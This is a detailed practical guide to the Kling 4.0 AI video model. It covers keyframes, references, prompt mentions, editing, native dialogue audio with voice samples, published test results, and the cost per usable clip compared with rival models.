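A long take is usable only if all of it comes out well. Suppose each half of a scene comes out well with probability p, independently of the other half. A 30-second take then works with probability p², so you have to generate 30/p² seconds of video on average to get a good one. Two 15-second clips need an average of 15/p seconds each, or 30/p together.

If p is 50%, that means generating 120 seconds of video for the single take and 60 for the two clips. If p is 90%, the figures are 37 and 33, and the small difference is hardly worth a visible join. The calculation overstates the figure for the long take a little, because if a take goes wrong at second 20, you can keep the first 20 seconds and generate only the rest.

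Two clips are better than one when the scene has a natural cut, such as a change of place, time or camera angle, or when one difficult moment keeps spoiling an otherwise good take. Scenes longer than 30 seconds have to be joined from multiple clips.

A single take is worth the extra attempts when the scene depends on unbroken movement. The circus dive or an actor's slow change of expression would lose most of its effect with a cut in the middle.

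The baker's scene could be one take or two clips. If the long version keeps failing, the best place to split it is the doorway, at about 14 seconds, where the light and setting change anyway. The first clip ends as she steps inside, and the second begins at the counter from a new angle, so small differences in the picture will look like the result of an ordinary cut.

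## Controlling a clip with keyframes and reference material

Many different women could fit a prompt for a baker with short grey hair. Pictures and videos narrow the choice, and Kling 4.0 accepts them as keyframes or references. A keyframe fixes what is on screen at a certain point in the clip. A reference guides how something looks, moves or sounds, without fixing any frame. Runware's documentation for an earlier Kling model similarly distinguishes between images that hold a position in the clip and images that give general visual guidance.

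You need a keyframe if a lamp has to stand in the left third of the picture when it comes on. A reference is better if viewers have to recognise the same lamp from different angles across 20 clips, because with keyframes you would have to prepare new images for every clip.

On some platforms you have to choose between keyframes and references before you write the request. Muapi has a separate endpoint for each and lists none that takes both. Adobe's steps for Firefly include adding guiding images and videos, then keyframes, in the same sequence, so you may be able to combine them there.

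### How the model uses each kind of picture

Kling AI hasn't published how version 4.0 handles keyframes, but the open model Wan shows a common method. The program builds a second video as long as the clip, with the supplied images in their places and blank frames everywhere else, and compresses it in the usual way. It also makes a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions hold an image. For each position i in the clip, the network receives three things:

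(x_t,i , m_i · c_i , m_i)

Here x_t,i is the noisy video at step t, c_i is the compressed image, and m_i is 1 if position i has an image and 0 if not. Each denoising step changes the noisy video but leaves the image clean. To train the network, the developers give it some of the frames from ordinary videos and have it reconstruct the rest. It learns to reproduce the frames it receives and to fill the gaps with plausible movement.

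Unlike a keyframe, a reference has no fixed position in the clip, so the model has to process it differently. Kling O1, a predecessor of 4.0, processes text and image tokens together. A photo of an apron becomes a group of tokens alongside those of the video, and the model can use them to generate the apron in second 2 and again in second 25. But no frame has to look like the photo, and the prompt partly determines which features of the photo matter.

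This also explains why reference videos require more processing than reference images. By Wan's figures, a 720p image adds 3,600 tokens, so ten images would add less than 6% to the token count of a 30-second clip. A 10-second reference video would add about 216,000 tokens, or a third. Kling's figures may differ, but Muapi charges for the seconds of reference video as well as for the output.

### Keyframes: number, shape and timing

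A clip can have up to ten keyframes, including the first and last frames. Muapi's endpoint takes a first frame, up to eight middle frames and a last frame. Kling AI's announcements also give ten as the maximum, and 数字生命卡兹克 found that the old control for first and last frames now accepts up to ten. Morphic's specifications list "up to 10" keyframes "plus first and last frame control", which could suggest a total of twelve, but its FAQ describes the change as going from a start and end frame to as many as ten keyframes.

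Short clips allow fewer frames. Muapi accepts 4 for a 3-second clip and 10 for clips of 9 seconds or longer. It doesn't publish the limits in between, but both figures fit a rule of one frame per second plus one, so a 5-second clip would probably take 6.

The video takes the aspect ratio of the first frame. If you start with a square product photo, you get a square video, even if the other four images are widescreen. Cropping all the images to the same aspect ratio before uploading is safest, because otherwise the model has to invent or cut away the edges.

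The published material doesn't settle whether the user sets when each middle frame appears or the model spaces the frames evenly. In the text 杨 published in September, Kling AI says users can set the key moments freely, which could refer to their timing or only to their content. Morphic says keyframes put each beat where you want it. Muapi describes the endpoint without mentioning a time setting. According to Runware's older documentation, users can pair an image with a position, but they can supply only two images.

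You can test this by generating an 8-second clip with three keyframes and writing in the prompt that the middle one should appear at second 2. If it appears at second 4, the spacing is even regardless of the prompt. If it appears near second 2, the prompt has some influence, though one clip doesn't show how reliable that is. Until you have run the test, it is best to plan scenes that work with even spacing.

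Keyframe numbering also differs between platforms. In Morphic's sample prompt, keyframe 1 is the opening picture and keyframe 10 is the closing one. On Muapi, the opening picture is `@first_frame` and `@keyframe_1` is the second picture. If you copy a prompt from one platform to the other, the number of every keyframe between the first and last will be off by one.

### References and saved elements

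A request can include up to 15 references in total. The limits for each type add up to 25, so a request can't reach every limit at once.

| Type | Maximum | Conditions on Muapi |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 | None listed |
| Videos | 5 | 2 to 30 seconds each, 30 seconds together |
| Elements | 7 | 2 to 4 images, or one video of 3 to 8 seconds, for each |
| Voices | 3 | Full model only |

Reference videos can total at most 30 seconds, so five clips can average only 6 seconds each, and one 30-second clip leaves no room for a second.

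In the reseller fal's description of an earlier Kling model, an element sets a subject's identity, outline, clothing and styling and keeps them the same through the clip, while a plain image sets the colours, lighting, materials and general look without representing a particular subject. An element is therefore the better choice for a person or product that has to stay recognisable. It also shows the subject from several sides, so the model has less to invent when the person turns round.

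The pictures should show everything that will appear in the clip. *视频也能P* (高 and 葛, 2026) summarises a course on commercial work with Kling whose teacher insists on including a character's upper body, because otherwise the model makes it up. The teacher also recommends adding a sentence to the prompt about what each person wears. Neither tip comes with test results, but both are easy to follow.

### Mentions in the prompt

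An @ mention tells the model which file a word in the prompt refers to. On Muapi, images and videos have numbers in the order of upload, such as `@image_1` and `@video_1`, while elements and voices go by name. A prompt for a bakery's advertisement could look like this:

```
@baker carries the loaf from @image_1 to the window.
Use only the camera movement from @video_1.
Take the colours and the light from @image_2.
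```

Muapi rejects a request if any mention lacks matching material. Without that check, the model might misinterpret `@image_3`, and the customer might pay for a clip with the wrong object in it. Usual causes include a misspelt element name or the use of `@image_1` in a request to the keyframe endpoint, where the images have other names. A social media handle in the prompt might also trigger a rejection.

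The check doesn't catch every mistake. Suppose you upload four images and later delete the second. If the prompt still mentions `@image_4`, the server rejects the request because only three images remain. But if the prompt mentions only `@image_3`, the request goes through, and the mention now points to what used to be the fourth image. A program that builds requests should create the file list and the mentions from the same data.

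Muapi has a rule for prompts that mention missing material, but none for material that the prompt doesn't mention. Unmentioned files may still affect the video, so it's best to leave out any that the prompt doesn't need.

### Storyboards and 3D previews

According to the release text that 杨 published in October, reference images can be ordinary pictures, views of a character from three sides, grids of several pictures, storyboards or wireframe drawings. A storyboard shows the planned shots in order, and many film-makers find drawing one easier than describing the shots. To avoid a stick figure like the one in 差评's test, users can add "use the drawings only for positions and the order of events" to the prompt.

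Two types of reference video carry even less detail. An untextured 3D preview shows the scene as plain grey shapes. A depth video shows how far each point is from the camera, usually in shades of grey. Both record where things are and how the camera moves, but hardly anything about colour or material, so they don't determine the scene's overall look.

For the baker's scene, you could build a street and a shop from simple boxes in a 3D program, move a dummy through the door and record the camera's path. You then pass the recording as `@video_1` and add images of the baker and the shop. This takes more work than writing a prompt, but you can correct the camera's path in the preview before paying for a generation. Kling AI lists these inputs but doesn't publish figures on how closely the model follows them.

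Ordinary film can do the same job. The reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 describes a trial with a continuous shot from the first *Lord of the Rings* film. The reviewer prompted the model to keep the framing and camera movement, move the action to the place in the first image and replace the wizard with the robot in the second. The robot's face is a screen, which was to show a worried expression until a butterfly reached the robot's hand, then the happy expression in the third image. The reviewer presents the clip as a success and mentions no faults, but doesn't say how many attempts it took. The prompt is still a good example because it gives each of the four files one purpose.

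### Editing an existing video

Kling 4.0 can also edit existing videos. Kling AI says users can add, alter or remove people, objects and backgrounds with any combination of text, images and elements. They can also change the style, weather, colours, materials, framing and camera angle. Morphic's example turns an uploaded clip into a dusk scene with warm lamps and wet pavement.

Editing a clip is useful when a take is nearly right. If the baker's scene works except for a parked car in the street, a new generation could lose the parts that worked. For earlier Kling models, Adobe recommends refining a clip with an editing prompt instead of generating it again. In the course that 高 and 葛 summarise, a short instruction is enough to remove a person from a video.

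A generative model produces the edited clip, so parts you didn't mention can change. It helps to state what has to stay, for example "remove the car and keep the baker, the shutters and the camera movement unchanged". You can then compare both versions side by side, checking the face, the hands and any lettering for differences. On Muapi, `keep_original_sound` keeps the audio of a reference video.

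Editing can also help with movements that are hard to describe in words. In one example, the course's teacher takes a video of someone performing a military boxing routine and has Kling replace the person with the new character in front of a green screen. The teacher then uses an editing program to place the character in the final scene. This adds a step, but the movement comes from a real person.

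### Rebuilding an advertisement with a new product

Kling AI says the model can also analyse the camera work and narrative structure of an existing advertisement and make a similar video with a different product, cast or setting. The company suggests using this for product advertisements, social media clips, fashion, cosmetics and electronics.

It works best if you analyse the advertisement yourself first. Suppose a 15-second perfume advertisement opens with a close-up, follows a woman through a room and ends with the bottle on a table. To rebuild it for a lamp, you could save the lamp as an element, upload the advertisement as `@video_1` and write:

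```
Follow the order of shots, the pacing and the camera movement
of @video_1. Replace the perfume bottle with @lamp in every shot.
Replace the woman with @designer. The room is a small study.
In the last shot, @lamp stands on the desk and is switched on.
No text or logos from @video_1 appear.
```

Swapping in a product of a different size causes problems. A hand can close around a perfume bottle but not a desk lamp, so the prompt has to replace any shot in which someone holds the product. The last line of the prompt is meant to keep brand names from the original out of the new clip. Closely imitating someone else's advertisement also raises questions of rights, even without the logo.

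### A 12-second product scene with five keyframes

The lamp scene can also show how keyframes work. It lasts 12 seconds and uses five images, within the limit of ten. Spaced evenly, the images are three seconds apart, so the plan works whether or not the user can set their times.

| Time | Name on Muapi | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | `@first_frame` | A desk at dusk, seen from the front, with the lamp off |
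| 3 s | `@keyframe_1` | The same view, closer, with a fingertip on the switch and the lamp still off |
| 6 s | `@keyframe_2` | The same close view without the hand, and with the lamp on |
| 9 s | `@keyframe_3` | The lamp's joint in close-up from the left |
| 12 s | `@last_frame` | The lit lamp from the front, with empty wall on the right for a caption |

Each image differs from the one before in one or two ways. Between 3 and 6 seconds, only the hand and the light change. In the next two intervals, only the camera position changes.

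If a real lamp is available, the best source images are photos taken with a camera on a tripod, because the product details are correct and the desk stays the same between shots. Otherwise, an image model can make the set. *首发实测Kling Image 4.0* (毕, 2026) reports Kling AI's claim that its new image model can produce up to ten connected pictures at once, the same number as the keyframe limit. 毕 found small flaws in the realism of a test portrait, so the pictures need checking before they go into a video. Another option is to make one good picture and edit it to produce the other four.

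The prompt describes what happens between the images:

```
One continuous 12-second shot with no cuts, at normal speed.
0-3s: From @first_frame, the camera pushes in slowly. A hand
comes in from the right and touches the switch: @keyframe_1.
3-6s: The camera holds still. The finger presses, the lamp comes
on at once, and the hand leaves to the right: @keyframe_2.
6-9s: The camera orbits to the left and closes in on the joint,
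without pausing: @keyframe_3.
9-12s: The camera pulls back and returns to the front, ending
on @last_frame. The lamp stays on.
The lamp, desk and wall do not change. No one's face appears.
```

The course that 高 and 葛 summarise explains why a prompt should describe both action and camera. If the prompt leaves out what the character does, the model generates the simplest movement that connects the two pictures, so the hand might fade in next to the switch instead of reaching for it.

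A good result opens on the first image, closes on the last and comes very close to the other three. The model has to fill in the path of the hand, the way the light spreads over the desk and the view of the lamp during the orbit. The orbit is the riskiest part for the product itself, because the camera passes angles that no image shows. If the lamp's joint bends or gains a screw, an extra keyframe halfway through the orbit should help.

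You can check the clip by stopping it at 3, 6 and 9 seconds and comparing each frame with its image. The lamp should also come on between 3 and 6 seconds. If it comes on much earlier or later, the frames aren't at their planned times.

Five images in 12 seconds is already a lot. According to the course's rule of thumb, 10 seconds may need five key images or only one, and these should show the main emotional moments or turning points in the story. A simpler version of this scene might need only the first, third and last images.

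### What goes wrong and how to correct it

The most common keyframe problem is probably that two images differ too much. If one shows the lamp from the front and the next, a second later, shows it from behind in another room, no normal camera movement connects them. The model may dissolve one image into the other, bend the furniture or cut. Kling AI's *Start and End Frames* (2025), a guide to an earlier version, recommends similar images for a smooth transition. If the images have to differ a lot, you can add one in between or allow more time. If the location changes, it is simpler to make two clips. To continue the action, you can use the last frame of the first clip as the first frame of the second.

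Movement can also slow down at each keyframe and then resume. 环球网's *可灵2.1首尾帧功能上线 破解AI视频转场难题*, a report on a Kling version from August 2025, describes this "braking" as a typical fault of AI transitions. Kling AI presented that version as an improvement, and 数字生命卡兹克, who made a short holiday clip from four keyframes with 4.0, still considers the transitions among the best available. If the movement does slow down, the images may be the cause. A picture of someone standing still can lead to a pause, while one with a foot in the air suggests that the walk continues. Removing a keyframe in the middle of a movement can also help.

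When a face changes between keyframes, the cause is often a difference between the images themselves. Two separately generated portraits of "the same" woman may differ slightly in the jaw or the distance between the eyes. The model has to match both, so her face shifts from one to the other over a few seconds, and no prompt can fix that. Cropping the faces out of all the images, enlarging them to the same size and comparing them side by side before uploading helps to catch such differences. If the faces differ, it is better to make the images again from one original. If they match and the face drifts only in between, she is probably turning too far between two frames, and another keyframe or a smaller turn may help. If identity matters more than composition, an element may be the better tool.

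References can contradict each other. An element may show the baker in a blue apron while an image shows her in a white one, or a video shot at noon may accompany a picture of a street at night. The clip may then mix the two, or the apron may change colour halfway through. You can fix this by limiting each file to one purpose, as in "use only the camera movement from `@video_1`", and removing files that repeat information. If the source of a fault isn't obvious, you can find it by starting again with the most important reference and adding the others one at a time. Filling all 15 places in the first attempt makes it very hard to find the file responsible.

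Some problems remain even with good references. In *实测可灵4.0*, a test for the technology site 雷峰网, 李 (2026) tried to recreate a dance from the film *House of Flying Daggers* in which the dancer strikes drums with her long sleeves. The costume and the ring of drums, which were set by reference images, came out reasonably well, but the dancer kept hitting the drums with her hands. 李 specified that the drums must not move and that only the ends of the sleeves could touch them, then divided the 15 seconds into phases. After seven or eight revisions, the dancer still didn't use her sleeves throughout, and in some versions the drums moved by themselves.

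The test used images and text, and 李 points out that it had no shot-by-shot storyboard. Images of a costume and a drum don't show how a sleeve hits a drum, so adding more text about the contact was unlikely to help much. A keyframe of the sleeve on the drumhead or a reference video of the movement would provide that information, though neither is certain to work. The same model did better with a solo dance in the style of *Singin' in the Rain*, for which 李 supplied four pictures. If two or three rewrites of the prompt don't fix a fault, it makes more sense to change the type of input or cut to another angle at the moment of contact than to keep rewriting.

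## Generating speech and sound with the picture

Kling 4.0 generates sound and picture together, which is called native audio. The older method is to finish a silent video first, then add speech, effects and music.

The difference matters most when someone speaks on screen. In a silent clip of the baker talking, her mouth movements are already fixed. If her mouth closes where the line has an open vowel, no change to the audio can fix that. A joint model can still adjust both, because it generates the lips and the words during the same denoising steps. Footsteps and impacts are easier to add later, since the finished video shows when a foot lands. A sound model still has to infer sounds whose source is out of view, such as a tray dropped behind the counter.

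*Kling-Foley* (2025) describes a system of the older kind, which adds sound to a finished video without changing the picture. It uses the video and a text description to generate a mono spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies sound at each moment. Another module converts the result to stereo.

### How one joint model works

Kling AI hasn't published how version 4.0 generates sound. The closest documented method comes from Kling's parent company: Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Sonate*, describe a joint model built at Kuaishou. No announcement ties it to Kling 4.0. It works in four steps:

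1. A program converts the spoken lines into phonemes, the sound units of a language. Separate texts describe the picture and the sound.
2. An encoder turns a voice sample into one list of numbers that represents the speaker's timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable. The model adds this list to every phoneme of that speaker's lines.
3. The model starts from random noise for both picture and sound. One network processes the two together with the text and removes the noise in 20 steps.
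4. Two decoders turn the results into video frames and a soundtrack.

For phoneme i in a line by speaker k, the second step is

p′_i = p_i + s_k + d_k

where p_i represents the phoneme, s_k the voice and d_k the speaker's number in the dialogue. Without a voice sample, s_k is zero and the voice depends on the text description alone.

Sound adds little computation. MM-Sonate's compressed audio has 43 positions per second, or about 1,300 for a 30-second clip, while the picture for a clip of that length came to roughly 650,000 tokens in the Wan illustration.

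Qiang and colleagues compared five joint models, including their own, with three systems that add sound in a separate step. On a standard lip-sync score, where higher is better, the joint models reached 3.9 to 6.5 and the separate systems 2.7 to 2.9. The two groups' scores for overall sound timing overlapped. This fits the idea that joint generation helps lip sync more than the timing of other sounds, such as footsteps, although the separate systems were also older and weaker. According to *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), lip-sync scores often differ from what viewers perceive, because a model can raise them by exaggerating lip movement.

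MM-Sonate can lose synchronisation when a head turns far to the side, the camera moves fast or something covers the face, and it handles only clips of 3 to 15 seconds. *Encore* (2026), which presents a system for clips of any length, describes earlier joint models as producing either short, well-synchronised clips or longer clips without speech. The last lines of a 30-second Kling 4.0 take therefore need to be checked as carefully as the first.

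### Versions, languages and accents

Native audio reached Kling with version 2.6, which Kuaishou released on 3 December 2025.

| Version | Longest clip | Languages for speech | What changed in the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 10 seconds | Chinese, English | First native audio |
| 3.0 | 15 seconds | Adds Japanese, Korean, Spanish | Accents and dialects; better matching of lines to three or more speakers |
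| 4.0 | 30 seconds | Adds Portuguese, German, French, Hindi | Two-channel stereo; closer lip matching |

The last column gives Kuaishou's own description, which doesn't specify whether 4.0 generates two channels directly or, like Kling-Foley, converts a mono track.

The announcement that 杨 reproduced in September lists Beijing, Northeastern, Sichuanese, Taiwanese and Cantonese speech for Chinese, and American, British and Indian accents for English. Neither this list nor the list of languages is described as complete, and Morphic also advertises an Australian accent.

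Kling 4.0 may translate dialogue written in an unsupported language into English. Kling AI says version 3.0 does this. A short test line in Italian, for example, would show whether 4.0 does too.

### Line, speaker, accent and voice sample

The most detailed instructions are in Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO 2.6 User Guide* (2025). They predate 4.0, but most of them only make the text less ambiguous:

- Put the spoken words in quotation marks.
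- Give each speaker one label, such as `[Baker]`, and repeat it instead of writing "she" or "the woman".
- Describe what the speaker does just before the line, so that the model can connect the voice with a body.
- Give each speaker a different voice and mood.
- Mark the change of speaker with a word such as "immediately". Otherwise one character may speak both lines.

A few words next to a line of dialogue are enough to set the accent. In Morphic's example, a tailor says "Welcome back" in English with a soft British accent.

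A voice sample gives more control over who seems to be speaking, provided that person has agreed to its use. For version 2.6, Kling AI asks for 5 to 30 seconds of one person talking at a steady pace in a neutral mood, without background noise. A model may copy noise as part of the voice, a weakness that Qiang and colleagues report for MM-Sonate. In their tests, listeners judged the copied English voice consistent in 85% of single-speaker clips and 75% of dialogues, so a sample doesn't guarantee the right voice.

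On Muapi, writing `@baker_voice` in the prompt selects the voice sample of that name. The mention belongs directly after the speaker's label. Kling AI's examples of failed prompts put it at the end of the line, inside the quotation marks or after two different characters. With Flash, the voice goes in a saved element's `voice_url` field instead. If an element already has a voice, Kling AI advises against describing another one in the prompt.

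### Keeping the sound of a reference video

Muapi's `keep_original_sound` setting lets you change the picture of a reference video while keeping its recorded sound. For example, you could move a filmed interview from an office to a garden and keep the speaker's recorded voice.

The setting should be off when the video is only a reference for camera movement, or the music from the perfume advertisement could end up in the new lamp clip. Muapi doesn't explain how the old sound combines with newly written lines, or what fills the gap if the new clip is longer than the reference. If you need both old and new sound, it is safer to combine them in an editing program.

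### An independent test of Kling 3.0

No one seems to have published measurements of Kling 4.0's sound. 数字生命卡兹克 focused on length, movement and references. 差评 generated a clip of a quarrel that turns into a fight and praised its emotion, but didn't compare the spoken words with a script.

The best evidence concerns the previous version. *CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Kling 3.0 and 3.0 Omni, on 900 prompts, of which 439 asked for a single shot and 461 for two to nine shots. Each model generated three clips of about 10 seconds per prompt, and specialised programs and AI judges scored them.

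| Measure | Kling 3.0, one shot | Kling 3.0, several shots | Best model, one shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words match the script (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Right speaker, from 2 to 10 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Mouth shapes match the speech (higher is better) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Delay between lips and voice (lower is better) | 2.8 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Requested sounds are present (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

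Kling 3.0 Omni did better on matching speech to the right speaker (7.1) and on lip delay (1.8) in single shots, but slightly worse on getting the words right (0.74). Kling's limit on prompt length forced the researchers to prompt it in Chinese, while the other models received English prompts. The much higher limit in 4.0 should allow a fairer test.

Cuts lowered Kling 3.0's combined audio score on speech prompts far more than extra speakers did. The score was 66.1 for one speaker in a single shot, 65.4 for more than one speaker in a single shot, and 54.0 for one speaker across several shots. This favours generating dialogue as one continuous shot, or as separate clips that you join yourself.

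Liu and colleagues also describe faults across the models. The models cut long lines off before the end and added invented speech to short ones. When two people had to talk at once, the models usually made them take turns, dropped a line or moved both mouths to the same words. Background sound often vanished under speech.

An older comparison, in *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), is more favourable to Kling. It tests a rival model against Kling 2.6. Most comparisons of speech quality, synchronisation and overall audio quality ended in ties, and the rest favoured Kling, but the rival followed instructions about sound more closely. The results in Kling's favour are fairly credible because the rival's developers reported them and had little reason to favour a competitor, but Kling 2.6 is now two generations old.

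### A dialogue for two speakers

A script has to fit the clip, since both too many and too few words can cause faults. Unhurried English runs at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second. If T is the length of the clip and q the number of seconds without speech, the number of words is about

2.5 × (T − q)

A 30-second clip with 8 to 10 seconds of silence therefore has room for 50 to 55 words. Kling AI's examples are somewhat denser. The fullest two-speaker prompts in the 2.6 guide have 25 to 29 words for a clip of at most 10 seconds, and a four-line conversation for 3.0 has 31 words for a clip of at most 15 seconds. At those rates, a 30-second clip would hold about 60 to 85 words, with little room for anything else.

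This prompt has 51 spoken words, or about 20 seconds of speech:

```
One continuous 30-second shot with no cuts. The camera stands
still and both faces stay visible.
Place: a small bakery at dawn. Light rain outside, a low oven
hum. No music.
[Baker]: a woman of about sixty in a blue apron, on the left.
[Courier]: a man of about thirty in a yellow rain jacket, on the
right. Low voice, Indian English accent.

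0-8s: The baker sets a loaf on the counter with a soft thud.
[Baker] @baker_voice says warmly: "You're early today. The rye
needs ten more minutes, but this loaf is still warm." The courier
stays silent.
8-15s: The courier wipes rain from his face. Immediately,
[Courier] says in a tired tone: "Then I'll wait. The bridge is
closed, and nobody else on this street is open." The baker stays
silent.
15-18s: Nobody speaks. An oven timer rings off screen, to the
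left. Both look left.
18-24s: The baker turns back. [Baker] @baker_voice says, surprised:
"There's the rye, sooner than I thought. How many do you need?"
24-30s: The courier nods. Immediately, [Courier] says, smiling:
"Four, please. And the warm one, for the road." Then nobody
speaks.
```

The prompt describes only the courier's voice because the baker's comes from a sample. The instructions about silence are meant to discourage invented speech and stop the wrong mouth from moving. Before sending the request, you can time the lines by reading them aloud, which also works for languages with longer or shorter words.

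### Checking the track and replacing it

It helps to check the words first without watching the picture. You write down what you hear, or use a speech recognition program, and compare the result with the script. The usual measure is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, missing and added words, and N is the number of words in the script. Three errors in the bakery dialogue give 3/51, or about 6%. A low rate can still hide a serious mistake, such as a wrong price in an advertisement. Recognition programs also sometimes turn a mumbled word into the likely one, so you should listen as well.

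Next, you can mute the clip and note whose mouth moves during each line. The sounds p, b and m are the most useful for checking lip timing, because the lips have to close for them. In the bakery scene, you could step through the frames for "bridge" near the start and "please" near the end. If only the second is late, the timing has drifted during the take.

The oven timer tests off-screen sound. It should ring once, while both people look left, and through headphones it should come from the left. The thud should come just as the loaf touches the counter, and the rain should continue under the speech.

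If a visible speaker gets a line wrong, regenerating the clip is usually better than replacing the voice track, because a new track would leave the lips forming the old words. Replacing the track makes more sense for a narrator who never appears, or when the exact wording matters and the speaker's mouth is hidden.

Background sound and music are worth replacing when a scene consists of several clips. In a rainy scene, for example, each clip has its own rain sound, and the change at the cut can be easier to notice than the change in the picture. One continuous recording of rain under the whole scene hides the change. But the voices and the generated rain share one track, so an editor can't simply remove the rain. If you plan to add background sound later, it is better to ask for a quiet room in the prompt. For a clip without speech, you can switch native audio off and add all the sound in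 editing.

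## What a clip costs and the competition behind the price

On Muapi, a 30-second 1080p clip from Kling 4.0 costs $7.05. A clip worth keeping usually costs more, because you also pay for the attempts you throw away.

### Price per second

Kling AI's own price for 4.0 may be different. The company hadn't published one by 15 October, when 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* compared prices across the market. For October, the price tracker CostBench lists Kling's API as a whole at $0.056 to $0.420 a second, with no separate figure for 4.0.

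Muapi's prices date from November 2026:

| | Per second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 720p | $0.094 | $0.94 | $1.88 | Not offered |
| Kling 4.0, 720p | $0.157 | $1.57 | $3.14 | $4.71 |
| Kling 4.0, 1080p | $0.235 | $2.35 | $4.70 | $7.05 |

A 30-second clip costs exactly twice as much as a 15-second one, although in the Wan illustration it needs three to four times the computation. Long takes are therefore fairly cheap for the computation they use, if they come out well.

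Reference videos make a clip more expensive, even though the rate per second falls to $0.094 at 720p and $0.141 at 1080p. Muapi applies the lower rate to the reference seconds as well as the output, and bills at least twice the output length. For an output of T seconds and reference videos of R seconds, the price is

rate × max(T + R, 2T)

A 30-second clip at 1080p then costs 60 × $0.141 = $8.46. The length of the reference makes no difference here because reference videos are limited to 30 seconds. The price could be higher only if Muapi also counts the seconds of video elements, which is unclear from its price list.

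For shorter clips, a reference longer than the output raises the price. A 10-second clip at 1080p costs $2.82 with a reference of up to 10 seconds, but $5.64 with one of 30 seconds. Trimming the reference to the length of the output avoids the extra charge, but trimming it further saves nothing.

Flash costs $0.126 a second with reference videos, but Muapi doesn't say whether the doubling applies. If the doubling did apply, a 20-second clip would cost $5.04, more than the full model's $3.76 at 720p, so the Flash rate probably covers only output seconds.

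Kling AI itself sells API use in prepaid units. CostBench's *All Kling API Plans & Pricing* lists one package at $5,670, after a 10% discount, for 45,000 units that expire after 180 days. If you leave more than a tenth of them unused, each unit you do use costs more than it would have without the discount. A small package is safer until you know how much you generate in a month.

### Cost per accepted clip

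If P is the price of one attempt and s is the share of attempts you keep, the average cost of an accepted clip is

P / s

At one in four, the 30-second clip at 1080p costs $7.05 / 0.25 = $28.20.

That is an average, and a single clip can cost much more. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of producing a usable clip, there is a 32% chance that four attempts will all fail. To be about 90% sure of getting a usable clip, you need a budget for eight attempts, or $56.40.

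The share of clips you can use matters more than the price per second. According to a broker's report cited by 钛媒体, creators could once use only about 20% of AI clips, while Seedance 2.0, a rival model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, reached up to about 90% in 2026. At Kling's price, each usable clip would cost $35.25 at a 20% share and $7.83 at 90%. Kling AI hasn't published a share for 4.0, and 90% is a best case for another model, so it is better to measure your own. Twenty attempts at the kind of scene you need give a rough estimate.

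Someone also has to watch every attempt. If that costs w in labor, the formula becomes (P + w) / s. Five minutes at $30 an hour adds $2.50 per attempt, which raises the $28.20 to $38.20.

### Whether drafts save money

Early users liked Flash for drafts, as 数字生命卡兹克 reports. For a 20-second clip, the sums look like this:

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four Flash drafts, one 1080p final | 4 × $1.88 + $4.70 | $12.22 |
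| Four attempts at 1080p | 4 × $4.70 | $18.80 |

The first total assumes that the final needs only one attempt, which is optimistic because the final is a new take. If it needs three, the total rises to $21.62 and the drafts cost more than they save.

If you would keep one in four 1080p attempts without drafts, the four drafts pay off only if they raise that share to at least 42%. With two drafts, 31% is enough. Drafts won't raise the share when clips fail by chance, such as when a hand goes wrong in most takes, so one or two drafts per version of the prompt are usually better value than four.

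### Rival prices at the same resolution

Most prices for rival models are in yuan. The table uses 6.67 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by the conversions in Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss in Third Quarter*.

| Model | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 4.0 | $0.157 | $0.235 | Reseller, November |
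| Kling 4.0 Flash | $0.094 | Not offered | Reseller, November |
| Kling's API before 4.0 | $0.135 | $0.18 | Kling AI in China, third quarter |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | $0.204 | No quote | Reseller, September |
| Vidu Q4 Preview (Shengshu) | $0.09 | $0.11 | Video from an image, October |
| HappyHorse 1.1 (Alibaba) | $0.135 | $0.18 | List price, June; 40% less with discount |

The prices for Vidu and the earlier Kling models come from 钛媒体's October comparison, and those for HappyHorse come from 程 (2026), *涨价与降价并存*. The Seedance quote is from 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, published in September. All these models can generate sound. Muapi's prices for Kling include it, but some of the other prices may not.

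ByteDance's list price for Seedance 2.5 is 70 yuan per million tokens. For a smaller version, Seedance 2.0 Mini, 程 gives both a token price and a price per second, which together imply about 21,700 tokens per second of 720p video. If Seedance 2.5 uses tokens at the same rate, a second costs about 1.52 yuan at list price. The reseller's quote of 1.36 yuan is about a tenth less, which is a plausible discount.

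At 720p, a 30-second clip costs $4.71 with Kling 4.0 and about $6.12 with Seedance 2.5, which makes Kling about 23% cheaper. But if you keep half of your Seedance clips, Kling is cheaper per clip you keep only if you keep at least 38% of your Kling clips.

Vidu Q4 costs much less than either, and at 1080p its price is under half of Kling's. At 1080p, Kling 4.0 on Muapi costs about 30% more than Kling AI charged for earlier models in China. The reseller's margin, a higher price for 4.0 or different prices abroad could each explain the difference.

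H3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is even cheaper, and users can run it on their own computers. 钛媒体 puts its generation cost at about 0.1 yuan ($0.015) a second, without giving a resolution, and its clips are at most 15 seconds long. One short-drama company spent 150,000 yuan to set it up. At Muapi's price, the same money buys about 40 hours of 720p video from Kling 4.0, so running H3 on your own hardware makes sense only for very large volumes. The company sometimes waited almost two hours for a finished clip, including revisions, and decided to keep buying Seedance as well.

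### Price cuts and rises in 2026

Prices moved in both directions during the year.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late March or early April | ByteDance's video app Jimeng raises a 15-second clip from 45 to 120 credits |
| 1 April | Kling AI takes 10% to 20% off credits for most paying members, for three months |
| 15 June | ByteDance releases Seedance 2.0 Mini at about 0.5 yuan a second, half the standard price |
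| 22 June | Alibaba releases HappyHorse 1.1, with 1080p 25% cheaper than in version 1.0 |
| July | Seedance 2.5 arrives, at a token price 52% above that of 2.0 |
| 31 July | MiniMax releases H3 and soon makes it open |
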